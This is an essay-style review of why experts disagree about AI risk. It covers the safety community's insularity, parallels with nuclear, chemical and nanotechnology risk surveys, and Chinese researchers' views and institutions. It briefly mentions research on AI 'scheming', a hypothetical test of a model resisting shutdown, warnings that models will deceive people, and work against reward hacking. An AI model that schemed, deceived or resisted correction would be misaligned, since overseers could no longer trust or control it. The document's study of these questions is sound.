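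David Krueger, a Montreal professor, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia give for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some say they are too busy, some that they don't know how to write such papers, and others that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. The last reason is the most troubling, because it assumes that outsiders would have nothing useful to add. Academics distrust safety researchers too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

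Insiders make similar complaints. Eight of the 17 safety experts McLean interviewed said that the field was too insular. McLean asked an open question about mistakes, so the other nine may not have thought of it. Two of the eight said that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, and another two wanted more contact with academia. Gillian Hadfield argued that many researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists, who see norms as arising from how people interact and changing over time, not as a fixed list. But several interviewees were criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, so some of this was criticism of a rival approach rather than self-criticism. Nobody from MIRI was available to respond.

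Insularity could distort results as well as waste effort. Critics quoted in Transformer compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to 1970s experiments on teaching language to apes. The researchers in those experiments read more into the apes' behaviour than was there. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. If their friends share that expectation, nobody may suggest a more ordinary explanation. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

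Companies add a barrier in the opposite direction by making unfavorable research harder to publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, legal and communications staff searching research papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there told Transformer that it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Outsiders may therefore see too little alarming evidence from companies and too much from the safety community around them.

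### A neglected theorem and other tests

One theorist published a proof at a leading conference that a certain kind of agent, with one setting high enough, would reach at least human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone. The post about it on the Alignment Forum got 22 upvotes and one comment. The theorist blamed the community's lack of curiosity, but it is hard to tell whether readers neglected the work or judged it fairly.

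One reader, who knew the paper and had put another by the same theorist on a syllabus, disagreed. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs include the truth about its world and that the agent can defer to a human mentor. The reader thought these assumptions made the result much less relevant to real systems, and that the system would be only as safe as its mentor. The theorist answered that the main result assumes nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old. The theorist added that most safety work makes equally strong assumptions, often without stating them, and that computer scientists routinely turn impractical algorithms into practical ones.

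They didn't settle the matter, but the reader accepted that most people in AI safety had not read the paper and that very few had the background to follow it. So the community as a whole did ignore the result, though at least one qualified person had read it and had a substantial objection. A busy machine-learning researcher who has never opened *Superintelligence* could similarly say that somebody she trusts has looked at it and wasn't convinced.

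The community has responded less warmly to criticism from sociologists. When someone posted the opening of Ahmed and colleagues' study on LessWrong, one reader replied that it was hard to read and its main point hard to find, and another suggested better formatting. Neither addressed the argument about the community's culture. By contrast, the summit's organiser answered the complaint about invitations point by point, and Grace wrote a long reply to critics of the AI Impacts surveys. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the community answers objections about sampling and proofs more readily than objections about its social habits.

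### The community's replies

Safety researchers usually defend publishing on forums on the grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. This defence is weaker for readers who doubt that AGI is so close, because the short timeline is one of the claims that outsiders ought to review. It would be more convincing if safety researchers posted first and sought outside review afterwards, as many other machine-learning researchers do.

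Nine of McLean's interviewees complained of too much theory. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early work against this charge, saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. He answers the complaint about what people chose to study, but not the complaint that they trusted the conclusions too much.

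Safety research has also become more visible at mainstream conferences. Roytburg and Miller count 510 papers on safety or ethics at their twelve conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. In their collection, such papers make up about 7% of those at NeurIPS. Part of the increase reflects the growth of the conferences, and the totals don't show whether members of the safety community had started to submit papers or other researchers had taken up safety topics. If other researchers had taken them up, the subject could enter the mainstream while the original community stayed as closed as before. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave some unflattering reasons in 2024 for academics' new interest in mechanistic interpretability: "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

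Members disagree about how open the community should be to outsiders. Krueger told McLean that safety researchers are too afraid of dramatic language such as "AI might take over", while four other interviewees thought that extreme or strange views put people off. The activist Holly Elmore suspected that the community was deliberately insular because some rationalists prefer to work only with like-minded people.

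By the spring of 2026 the argument had spread to politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes campaigners such as Alex McCoy and John Sherman, who want to ally with people worried about jobs, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a movement might drop existential risk, the one concern it ought to keep, and waste the credibility that experts give it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose circle long treated public persuasion as a distraction, have turned to it themselves.

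Leicht's objection also applies to the broader research field that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want. Reliability engineers and ethicists would bring expertise and make safety work respectable to colleagues who find talk of extinction absurd. But if most of the field's papers were about image classification errors, the field could grow for years without anyone in it testing whether advanced AI would seek power.

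## How discipline and employer shaped experts' judgements of earlier technologies

Experts on nuclear waste, industrial chemicals and nanotechnology also disagreed about risk by profession. There are at least four possible reasons for such a split. Training may give people knowledge that changes their estimate of the risk. People may choose a field because of views they already hold. Their employer may profit from one answer. Their field may also teach them to look for a particular kind of harm, as doctors look for tumours and engineers look for leaks.

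### Biologists, physicists and nuclear waste

In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stricter environmental rules and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented.

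Views of risk also varied by employer, independently of field. Scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large. The sample was big enough that, if it were split in half, a gap between 50% and about 56% agreement with a statement would count as significant.

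The larger number of women in biology can't fully explain why biologists worry more than scientists in other fields. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997), a survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, found that women saw substantially more nuclear risk than men, and that differences in scientific training didn't explain why. But a scientist's field had an effect in addition to that of gender. The location may have widened the gap between fields, because New Mexico has two nuclear weapons laboratories, which employ many of its physicists and engineers. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) had already examined opinion in the same two states.

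Biologists may worry about radiation because they know more about how it damages living tissue, or because they habitually look for that kind of harm. Their objection to imposing risks without consent is harder to explain by knowledge or habit, since it is a moral view. They may have held it before they chose biology or picked it up from colleagues.

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, came closer to separating facts from values. They compared the views of 872 scientists and engineers at four national laboratories with those of 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised nuclear programmes. All had at least a master's degree. They were given three models of how small doses of radiation affect cancer risk. In the "threshold" model, doses below a certain level do little or no harm. In the "linear"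 model, harm is proportional to dose, and in the "supralinear" model, small doses do disproportionate harm. Each person chose the model they thought most likely to be correct and the one they thought safety rules should assume.

The threshold model, which is the least alarming, was the most popular answer to the factual question in both groups. At the laboratories, 70% chose it. So did 48% of the Union's members, even though it was the model that suited the nuclear industry best.

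For safety rules, about half of each group (53% at the laboratories and 50% in the Union) chose a more cautious model than the one they believed, and almost nobody chose a less cautious one. The two groups therefore seem to have differed more about the facts than about how careful to be. However, people who already believed the supralinear model could not choose a stricter one, which may hide some of the Union's caution.

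Among people who believed the threshold model, those who favoured a more equal society or objected to imposing risks on others were more likely to want rules based on the supralinear model. After the team controlled for such values, life scientists were only slightly more likely to want those rules. But controlling for values could remove part of the effect of training. If studying biology makes people dislike involuntary risks, comparing biologists and physicists who dislike them equally leaves out that influence.

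Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' worries about nuclear power were partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. Barke and colleagues found that being liberal or conservative had no effect on the shift towards caution, but holding egalitarian views did, so a version of that idea could still be true.

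Barke and colleagues expected people's beliefs to vary with the organisation they belonged to, because people choose organisations they agree with, members influence one another, and the organisation may have interests of its own. They surveyed each person only once, so their results can't show how much each reason contributed.

### Toxicologists and unwelcome test results

In a survey of 170 American toxicologists, those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise the survey in *Intuitive Toxicology*; they published it in full in 1992, with Neil listed as Nancy Kraus. *Evaluating chemical risks*, a later British survey with 312 respondents, also found more favourable attitudes in industry than in universities.

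The American industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than those in academia and government that animal tests predict effects on human health. But only 22% of the industry toxicologists agreed that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in people, compared with 49% of academics and 53% of government employees.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 and reported the results in *Intuitive Toxicology II*. They wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology and got 150 replies. The table compares the members' answers with those of the Canadian public.

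| Share who agreed | An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's | If a chemical causes cancer in animals, it will in people |
|---|---|---|
| University toxicologists | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Government toxicologists | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| Industry toxicologists | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Canadian public | 60.3% | 82.3% |

Toxicologists in every sector trusted animal tests less once a test had found cancer, but the share who trusted them fell by 26 percentage points in industry and by only 12 or 13 elsewhere. Industry toxicologists worked more with human subjects and product testing, which could explain a general distrust of animal tests but doesn't easily explain why they distrusted mainly the tests that found cancer. Their employers' interests would explain that, and so would selection, if people who worry less about chemicals are more willing to work for companies that make them.

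An innocent explanation is also possible, since cancer tests on rodents typically use very high doses and people who test products for a living may have seen more false alarms. Slovic and colleagues don't choose between the explanations because employer was correlated with many kinds of experience. With 37 to 60 people in each group, a gap as large as the one between Canadian industry and universities would appear by chance about one time in ten. But the American gap was larger and in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

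Someone could ask AI researchers similar questions, starting with how well laboratory tests predict what a model does in ordinary use. The researchers would then judge a particular test. A random half would read that the model had resisted being switched off, and the other half that it had accepted correction. If company researchers trusted tests in general but dismissed the alarming result, they would resemble the industry toxicologists. Safety researchers might do the reverse and find fault with the reassuring result.

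Slovic and colleagues also showed the Canadian toxicologists the results of a real two-year study of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in male and female rats and mice. Only eight people agreed with the official expert panel on all four groups. Those who thought nuclear power plants posed a high risk to society tended to find the evidence of cancer stronger. Nuclear power is irrelevant to tumours in these rats and mice, so a general tendency to see danger probably affected how people read the data. That tendency, together with gender and two other answers, accounted for about 16% of the variation in their ratings.

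Discipline and employer shaped experts' judgements even when the experts had the results. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a review of research on risk, argues that values influence scientists especially when they work at the limits of their expertise. Every researcher is working at those limits when judging the risk of extinction from AI.

### Nanotechnology before anyone had measured the harm

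In exploratory interviews at a major American research university, most scientists who were developing nanotechnologies said the technologies posed no new or substantial risks. Most of the scientists who might later study the health effects worried about unforeseen and possibly substantial risks. The developers considered a narrower range of uncertainties and were less likely to think concerns about the risks rested on valid science.

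Much of the disagreement was about whether the materials were really new. A chemist who regards a nanoparticle as a very small piece of a familiar substance can rely on what is known about that substance, while a toxicologist who suspects that small size changes how the substance behaves in the body will want new tests. AI researchers similarly disagree about whether advanced AI will be another piece of software or a new kind of agent.

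Nanotechnology is in one respect the closest of these cases to AI, because the worried scientists had not yet studied the harm they feared. Their worry can't have come from their own results, so it must have come more from their general training or whatever drew them to health research. The interviews suggest that disciplinary background, sources of information and contact with other disciplines all played a part, but they don't show which mattered most. The contrast probably isn't limited to one campus, since *Risks as a point of view* also found experts' views of nanotechnology polarised between opportunity and risk.

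### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to building it. The idea, which grew out of MacKenzie's research on nuclear missile guidance, distinguishes three positions.

| Position | Example from missile guidance | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the knowledge | Engineers who design and test guidance systems | Fairly high |
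| Relies on the knowledge and is committed to the programme | Officers and officials who plan around missiles | Low |
| Distrusts the programme or is committed to a rival technology | Supporters of bomber aircraft | Highest |

The trough is named for the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge. The engineers, who are closest, know how many assumptions lie behind an accuracy figure. The planners in the middle are less uncertain because they see only the figure. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, was at the far end, where uncertainty rises again. He favoured bombers and made doubts about the missiles' accuracy an issue in his campaign.

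The three positions do not correspond neatly to AI developers, enthusiastic business users and safety researchers, respectively. A safety researcher who tests models for deception produces knowledge, often inside the company that made the model. A developer who owns shares in that company is committed to the programme. An academic who thinks language models are a dead end and works on an alternative resembles the supporters of bombers, though she may know as much about neural networks as anyone.

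Climate science has the same problem. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found it hard to tell producers of knowledge from users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting shortcomings in their own models, the opposite of what the trough predicts.

Even if everyone agreed on the positions, they would still have to specify what people are certain about. Doubting a missile's accuracy always counted against the missile. With AI, doubting that systems will become very powerful makes extinction seem less likely, while doubting that people can control them makes it seem more likely. Two equally uncertain researchers could therefore differ greatly in how concerned they are. P(doom) does not measure certainty either, because one person may be sure that 5% is about right and another may have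 picked it for lack of a better number.

O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey of AI researchers supports the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. To show this, they would need to compare researchers' closeness to AI with their uncertainty about it. They asked how much of each person's job involved AI, and about 230 respondents answered "slightly" or "not at all", but the published analysis doesn't relate those answers to uncertainty. It mainly shows that researchers have many different worries, and each researcher could still be quite certain of their own.

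Most of the comparisons with the British public show the opposite pattern. The researchers, who are closest to AI, were more certain about what AI companies should be allowed to use as training data, with 5% answering "don't know" compared with 25% of the public. They were also more positive about AI. Less than 1% of them thought that it could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

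This could still be consistent with the trough, which allows for very doubtful outsiders. But testing the trough requires a group in the middle, such as managers who have staked their business on AI without studying how it works, and the survey included no such group. The company researchers who thought the public worries too much can't serve as that group, because one could count them either as producers of knowledge or as people committed to the programme.

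The team could use its existing data to test whether people who work closely with a technology have more doubts about it. A quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. If closeness brings doubt, that share should be higher among people who work mostly on AI than among those who barely do. The test would be crude, because respondents can choose "neither" out of indifference as well as doubt.

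### Designs that could separate the causes

None of these studies followed people over time. As with recruits to AI safety, researchers could separate an employer's influence from selection by questioning toxicologists before and after they move from a university to industry. Suppose that 49 of 100 trusted a finding of cancer in animals before the move and only 22 did three years after it, matching the shares among the American academics and their colleagues in industry. Then something about the new job probably changed their minds. If only 22 trusted it before the move, industry attracted people who already had doubts.

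People can also adjust their opinions in advance to suit the job they hope to get. Job changes that people didn't choose, such as those after a university closes a department, would give a cleaner comparison. Even then, the new job could change their opinions through new experience rather than the employer's interest. The test with welcome and unwelcome results helps separate the two, because the employer's interest should make people stricter about unwelcome results in particular.

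Surveying students at the start and end of their studies would also help separate the effects of training from those of selection. Researchers could test whether people mainly notice the harms their field studies by describing the same fictional technology to biologists and engineers and randomly varying how it fails. If the biologists saw more danger than the engineers only when the failure made people ill, the likely cause would be that they notice that kind of harm more readily. If they saw more danger in every version, a difference in general values would be the more likely cause.

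### Where the comparison with AI fails

The scientists disagreed about how to extrapolate from existing data, such as the effects of higher doses of radiation, to low doses, whose effects are hard to detect. More data could therefore correct them. In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model, which was not the most popular model among either the laboratory scientists or the Union's members.

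AI has no comparable record for extinction or a permanent loss of control. Researchers have no past cases to count, no measured exposures and no animal tests, and the systems in dispute don't exist yet. Accidents with today's AI are relevant only to the early steps of the argument. So even if a well-designed study proved that employers influence AI researchers' estimates, it couldn't show whose estimate was closer to the truth.

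Many people become AI safety researchers because they fear AI, whereas few become biologists because they fear nuclear waste. In this respect, the safety community is more like the Union of Concerned Scientists than like a discipline. Selection therefore probably explains more of safety researchers' concern about AI than of biologists' concern about nuclear waste. Training probably explains less, because many safety researchers studied the same machine learning as the developers.

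AI Impacts found the same median estimate of extinction risk among AI researchers in industry and in universities. One might expect a bigger gap in AI than in toxicology if thin evidence leaves more room for an employer's influence, but the comparison was only a weak test of that influence.

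## Researchers and students in China

Researchers in China write a large share of the papers at the main machine-learning conferences, but few of them appear in the studies described so far. Only four of Gates's 97 interviewees worked there, as did about ten of the 327 respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers. Chinese researchers train the same kinds of models as their Western colleagues, but under a different government and amid a different public debate, so comparing the two groups' views could help show what makes researchers worry.

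Searches in English found no survey that asked machine-learning researchers in China how well they know the safety arguments, though one may exist in Chinese. The closest evidence comes from a poll of students at two universities and two surveys by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng's surveys mixed AI researchers with other people. Respondents in all three gave their opinions of AI but were not asked to restate a safety argument or say where it fails.

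### Zeng Yi's two surveys

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed 1,032 people between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. It defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. AI scholars and developers made up 29% of the sample, or about 300 people.

Of all respondents, 68% said that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77% said that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both opinions. The sample included 63 specially invited people with honours from China's main AI and computing associations. Of these, 72% saw an existential risk and 79% favoured development. The four-point difference in perceived risk isn't meaningful in so small a group, but concern about strong AI wasn't confined to beginners. People outside AI were somewhat more likely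 than those in the field to see an existential risk.

When Zeng and Sun asked what the risks were, the most common answer was that people couldn't control strong AI. Some respondents with honours expected such AI to compete with humans for resources, which is close to the instrumental convergence argument. They may have worked this out for themselves, read it in a safety text or seen it in a film.

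The 68% can't be compared with the probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys, and neither can the answers about a "plausible" catastrophe in Michael and colleagues' survey. Zeng and Sun also posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it through contacts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, so the survey has no response rate and we can't tell whom the sample represents.

Zeng's second survey followed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports answers from 566 people within a week of the letter. Of these, 27% supported the pause, another 6% wanted it to cover all large models, 31% opposed it, and 30% thought it would have no effect.

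Among respondents who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause, but 81% wanted a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in public-facing services. The exact percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people, so each could easily be ten points off. The framework question was also easy to agree with, since someone who cares only about privacy could support a framework that covers ethics, safety and governance.

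Some opponents of the pause thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, some wanted development and regulation to proceed together, and others thought that nobody would stop or that six months would change nothing. Only the respondents who called large models overrated disputed a step in the safety argument, the claim that capable AI will be built.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

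*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities in April 2024. It used online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan (up to about $2.80). Most of the questions came from American polls, so the results can be roughly compared with American ones.

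| Statement or question (shortened) | Students | American adults | American figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agreed | 35% | Ipsos |
| Pause large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against | YouGov |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it likely | YouGov |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
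| Worried little or not at all about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% | Rethink Priorities |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agreed | 70% | Rethink Priorities |

Most of the students (61%) disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26% agreed. No American poll included the same question. In the closest one, 59% of voters supported an agreement between the two countries to ban AI in drone warfare, but in another poll 71% opposed the sale of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The summary at the top of Corvino and Li's article lists 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation, apparently because 85.31% and 60.7% lost the digits before the decimal point.

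Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students worry less about existential risk than people in America and Europe. The figures on extinction and the pause support this, but the students were less likely than the American adults to be unworried about AI in daily life. Students are also younger and better educated than the average adult, so a comparison with students at Stanford and MIT would help to separate the effect of nationality from that of attending an elite university.

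The American polls on the pause took place in 2023, soon after the open letter, when the proposal was in the news. The wording differed too. Rethink Priorities changed a few words about who had signed the letter and found 51% of Americans in favour, rather than about 60%. Corvino and Li report whether students agreed that a threat to the human race was possible, but the question asked how *worried* they were, and a student can think a threat is possible without worrying about it.

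In both countries, people who ranked possible causes of human extinction put AI last, behind nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters. But when the students ranked only risks from AI, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Among the UCL researchers, who named their main worry without a list, existential risk came sixteenth. The students may have ranked it high because "existential" sounded the worst of the options on their list, even if most of them thought it unlikely.

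Only 17% of the students saw a threat to humanity, compared with 68% in Zeng and Sun's survey. Part of the gap comes from Zeng and Sun's earlier question, which asked about strong AI and so invited people to imagine that it exists. Only half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people. Even if all the students who saw a threat were in that half, they would make up only 35% of it, about half of Zeng and Sun's figure. The rest of the gap could come from the wording, the samples or the three years between the surveys, so neither figure alone shows what Chinese people think.

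Few of the students appear to have been machine-learning researchers, and the published results don't separate computer scientists from the rest. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than those at Peking University and were less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence. This fits the idea that technical knowledge makes people sceptical, but Tsinghua also focuses more on science, so its students differ in other ways.

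### Chinese respondents in international surveys

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers educated in Asia are somewhat more worried than others. In 2023, their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% overall, though answers in round numbers may exaggerate the difference. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many people who studied in Beijing now work in California, so the result is weak evidence about China. Still, it counts against the view that Asian researchers are unworried.

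Researchers educated in Asia also gave earlier dates in Grace's 2016 survey. They expected high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those educated in North America expected it within 74. Zeng and Sun, by contrast, concluded that Chinese respondents expected strong AI later than foreign researchers did, because 89% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. But that figure includes everyone who chose 2050, the most popular answer, and apparently leaves out only those who said never or gave no date, so it can't show that Chinese forecasts are late. Corvino and Li misread the figure further and report that around 90% expected strong AI *only* after 2120.

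In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, publishing the results on ethics and governance in 2021. Respondents had little trust in Chinese technology companies to develop AI in the public interest. This is mainly evidence of how an international group of researchers sees those companies, and only weak evidence of what people inside them believe.

About 8% of the UCL respondents who gave a country worked in China. That suggests roughly 300 of the people who named their main worry worked there. If they answered like everyone else, about ten of them named existential risk. With so few, even a rate twice as high as elsewhere could be due to chance.

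UCL offered its survey only in English. Chinese researchers who read and publish in English may still not want to write about their fears in it. Those who do answer probably read more English and have had more chances to come across the safety debate, so an English-only survey would tend to overstate how familiar Chinese researchers are with it. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely than others to answer AI Impacts' survey.

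### What leading scientists have argued

Scientists' speeches and papers show in more detail which arguments are circulating. The Logogram blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three prominent researchers, using mostly Chinese-language sources. They were chosen because they speak often about safety, so they aren't typical.

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevents a machine "superbrain" from surpassing the human brain, since machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. This closely matches the first step of the Western argument and includes a version of the intelligence explosion. He differed in hoping that a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity might merge into a grander stage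 of evolution, though he admitted that the superbrain could turn out to be angel or devil. According to the orthogonality thesis, more intelligence needn't bring better goals, so we can't rely on a superbrain being less narrow-minded than people.

In a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, Huang and six co-authors named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds that these roughly match categories used by Western safety researchers, but thinks much of the paper is confused. For example, it proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only copying a whole human brain would work. Interest in copying the brain recurs throughout Huang's work and has little to do with the texts that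 shaped the Western safety community.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because plotting one against the other would give a line at 45 degrees. Logogram suspects that he took the idea from a graph METR had published shortly before. Zhou's plan for trustworthy AGI includes systems that keep revising their understanding of human preferences, much as Stuart Russell has proposed. It also includes techniques that are still research goals, such as supervising AI more capable than people, so it is closer to a research agenda than a method for making AGI safe.

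Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, became concerned with AI safety because current systems are unreliable. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to predict and easy to fool, whereas safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that an AI can no longer be stopped. Zhang also believes that machines need some freedom to become intelligent, so they can't be both intelligent and completely obedient. He is chief scientist at a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to stress their unreliability.

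Zhang has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Taken literally, this is the film plot that one of Field's respondents called the biggest misconception about AI risk. Logogram thinks Zhang probably means a combination of long-term goals, situational awareness and the ability to plan. If so, his view is close to the standard argument, in which an AI must have goals and plans but need not have feelings.

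MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, warning that "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi has told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. In a February 2026 interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argued that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence and chose statements that support its case, so its document shows that such views exist in China but not how common they are.

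Other leading scientists in China doubt that today's methods lead to AGI at all and favour various other routes. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects their views. Like the AAAI respondents who doubted scaling, they leave open whether AGI would be dangerous. Zhu Songchun goes further in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the race is a struggle to control the narrative even more than a technological competition. A researcher who accepts this may treat American talk of superintelligence as a move in that struggle and see no reason to examine the arguments behind it.

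The translator of Zhu's essay notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general purpose AI", a broadly useful system that needn't resemble human thought. A Chinese researcher who predicts AGI may therefore be predicting less than an American who does. Corvino and Li had a similar problem with "transformative AI", which they rendered as "frontier AI".

### Safety research and institutions

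By 2024 a growing number of Chinese groups were publishing on the safety of advanced models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. It identified 11 key research groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Each had a senior researcher who had guided at least three of the papers. The previous report listed 13 groups but had a lower bar for inclusion.

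Some of this work deals directly with the core argument. A group at Tianjin University built a set of tests that covers "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. The group must have known at least part of the argument, though they may not have agreed with it. Many of the other papers concern watermarks, attacks that trick a model into misbehaving, or the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. Researchers could do this work without a view on extinction, like the reliability engineers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review.

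These counts end in May 2024, and Concordia released a new edition of the report in July 2026, so they show how the growth began, not how large the field is now. Later items in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, suggest that the growth has continued. In October 2026 the newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In May of that year, Concordia's own tests of leading models found better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

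China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), or in June according to MIRI. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a technology policy specialist at Tsinghua. MIRI says all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be lethal.

The word for "safety" in these names, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese "AI safety" project may be about hackers, leaked data or politics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions for testing whether a model meets a national safety standard. Some check whether the model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standard. Counting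 institutions or rules with "safety" in their names will therefore overstate Chinese concern about catastrophe. Concordia avoids part of the problem by leaving out research on the security of data and facilities.

Officials and their advisers who accept that humans could lose control of AI don't necessarily make that risk their top priority. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term. Many Western researchers seem to prioritize risks the same way. Practical incidents get faster attention. *AI Safety in China #26* relates that cybersecurity authorities, state media and several research groups all responded when OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, turned out to have security problems.

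Official language has since become stronger. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

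### Reactions to the calls for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow the development of frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Chinese officials rejected the idea within days. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman calling the American debate "fear-mongering". Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's angry reply.

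Many Chinese commentators saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A widely reposted Chinese article, *三大CEO呼吁AI“降速” 安全与发展的平衡之道* (2026) (roughly, "Three CEOs call for AI to slow down"), cites critics who said that a slowdown helps the leaders and holds back those catching up. It adds that two of the CEOs' companies were still announcing new computing deals and products on the day of the appeal. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, went further and claimed that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Two days earlier, an expert quoted in the same newspaper, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), had taken a somewhat different view, saying that even the winner of the race could not escape the risks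 of AI and that only cooperation would help.

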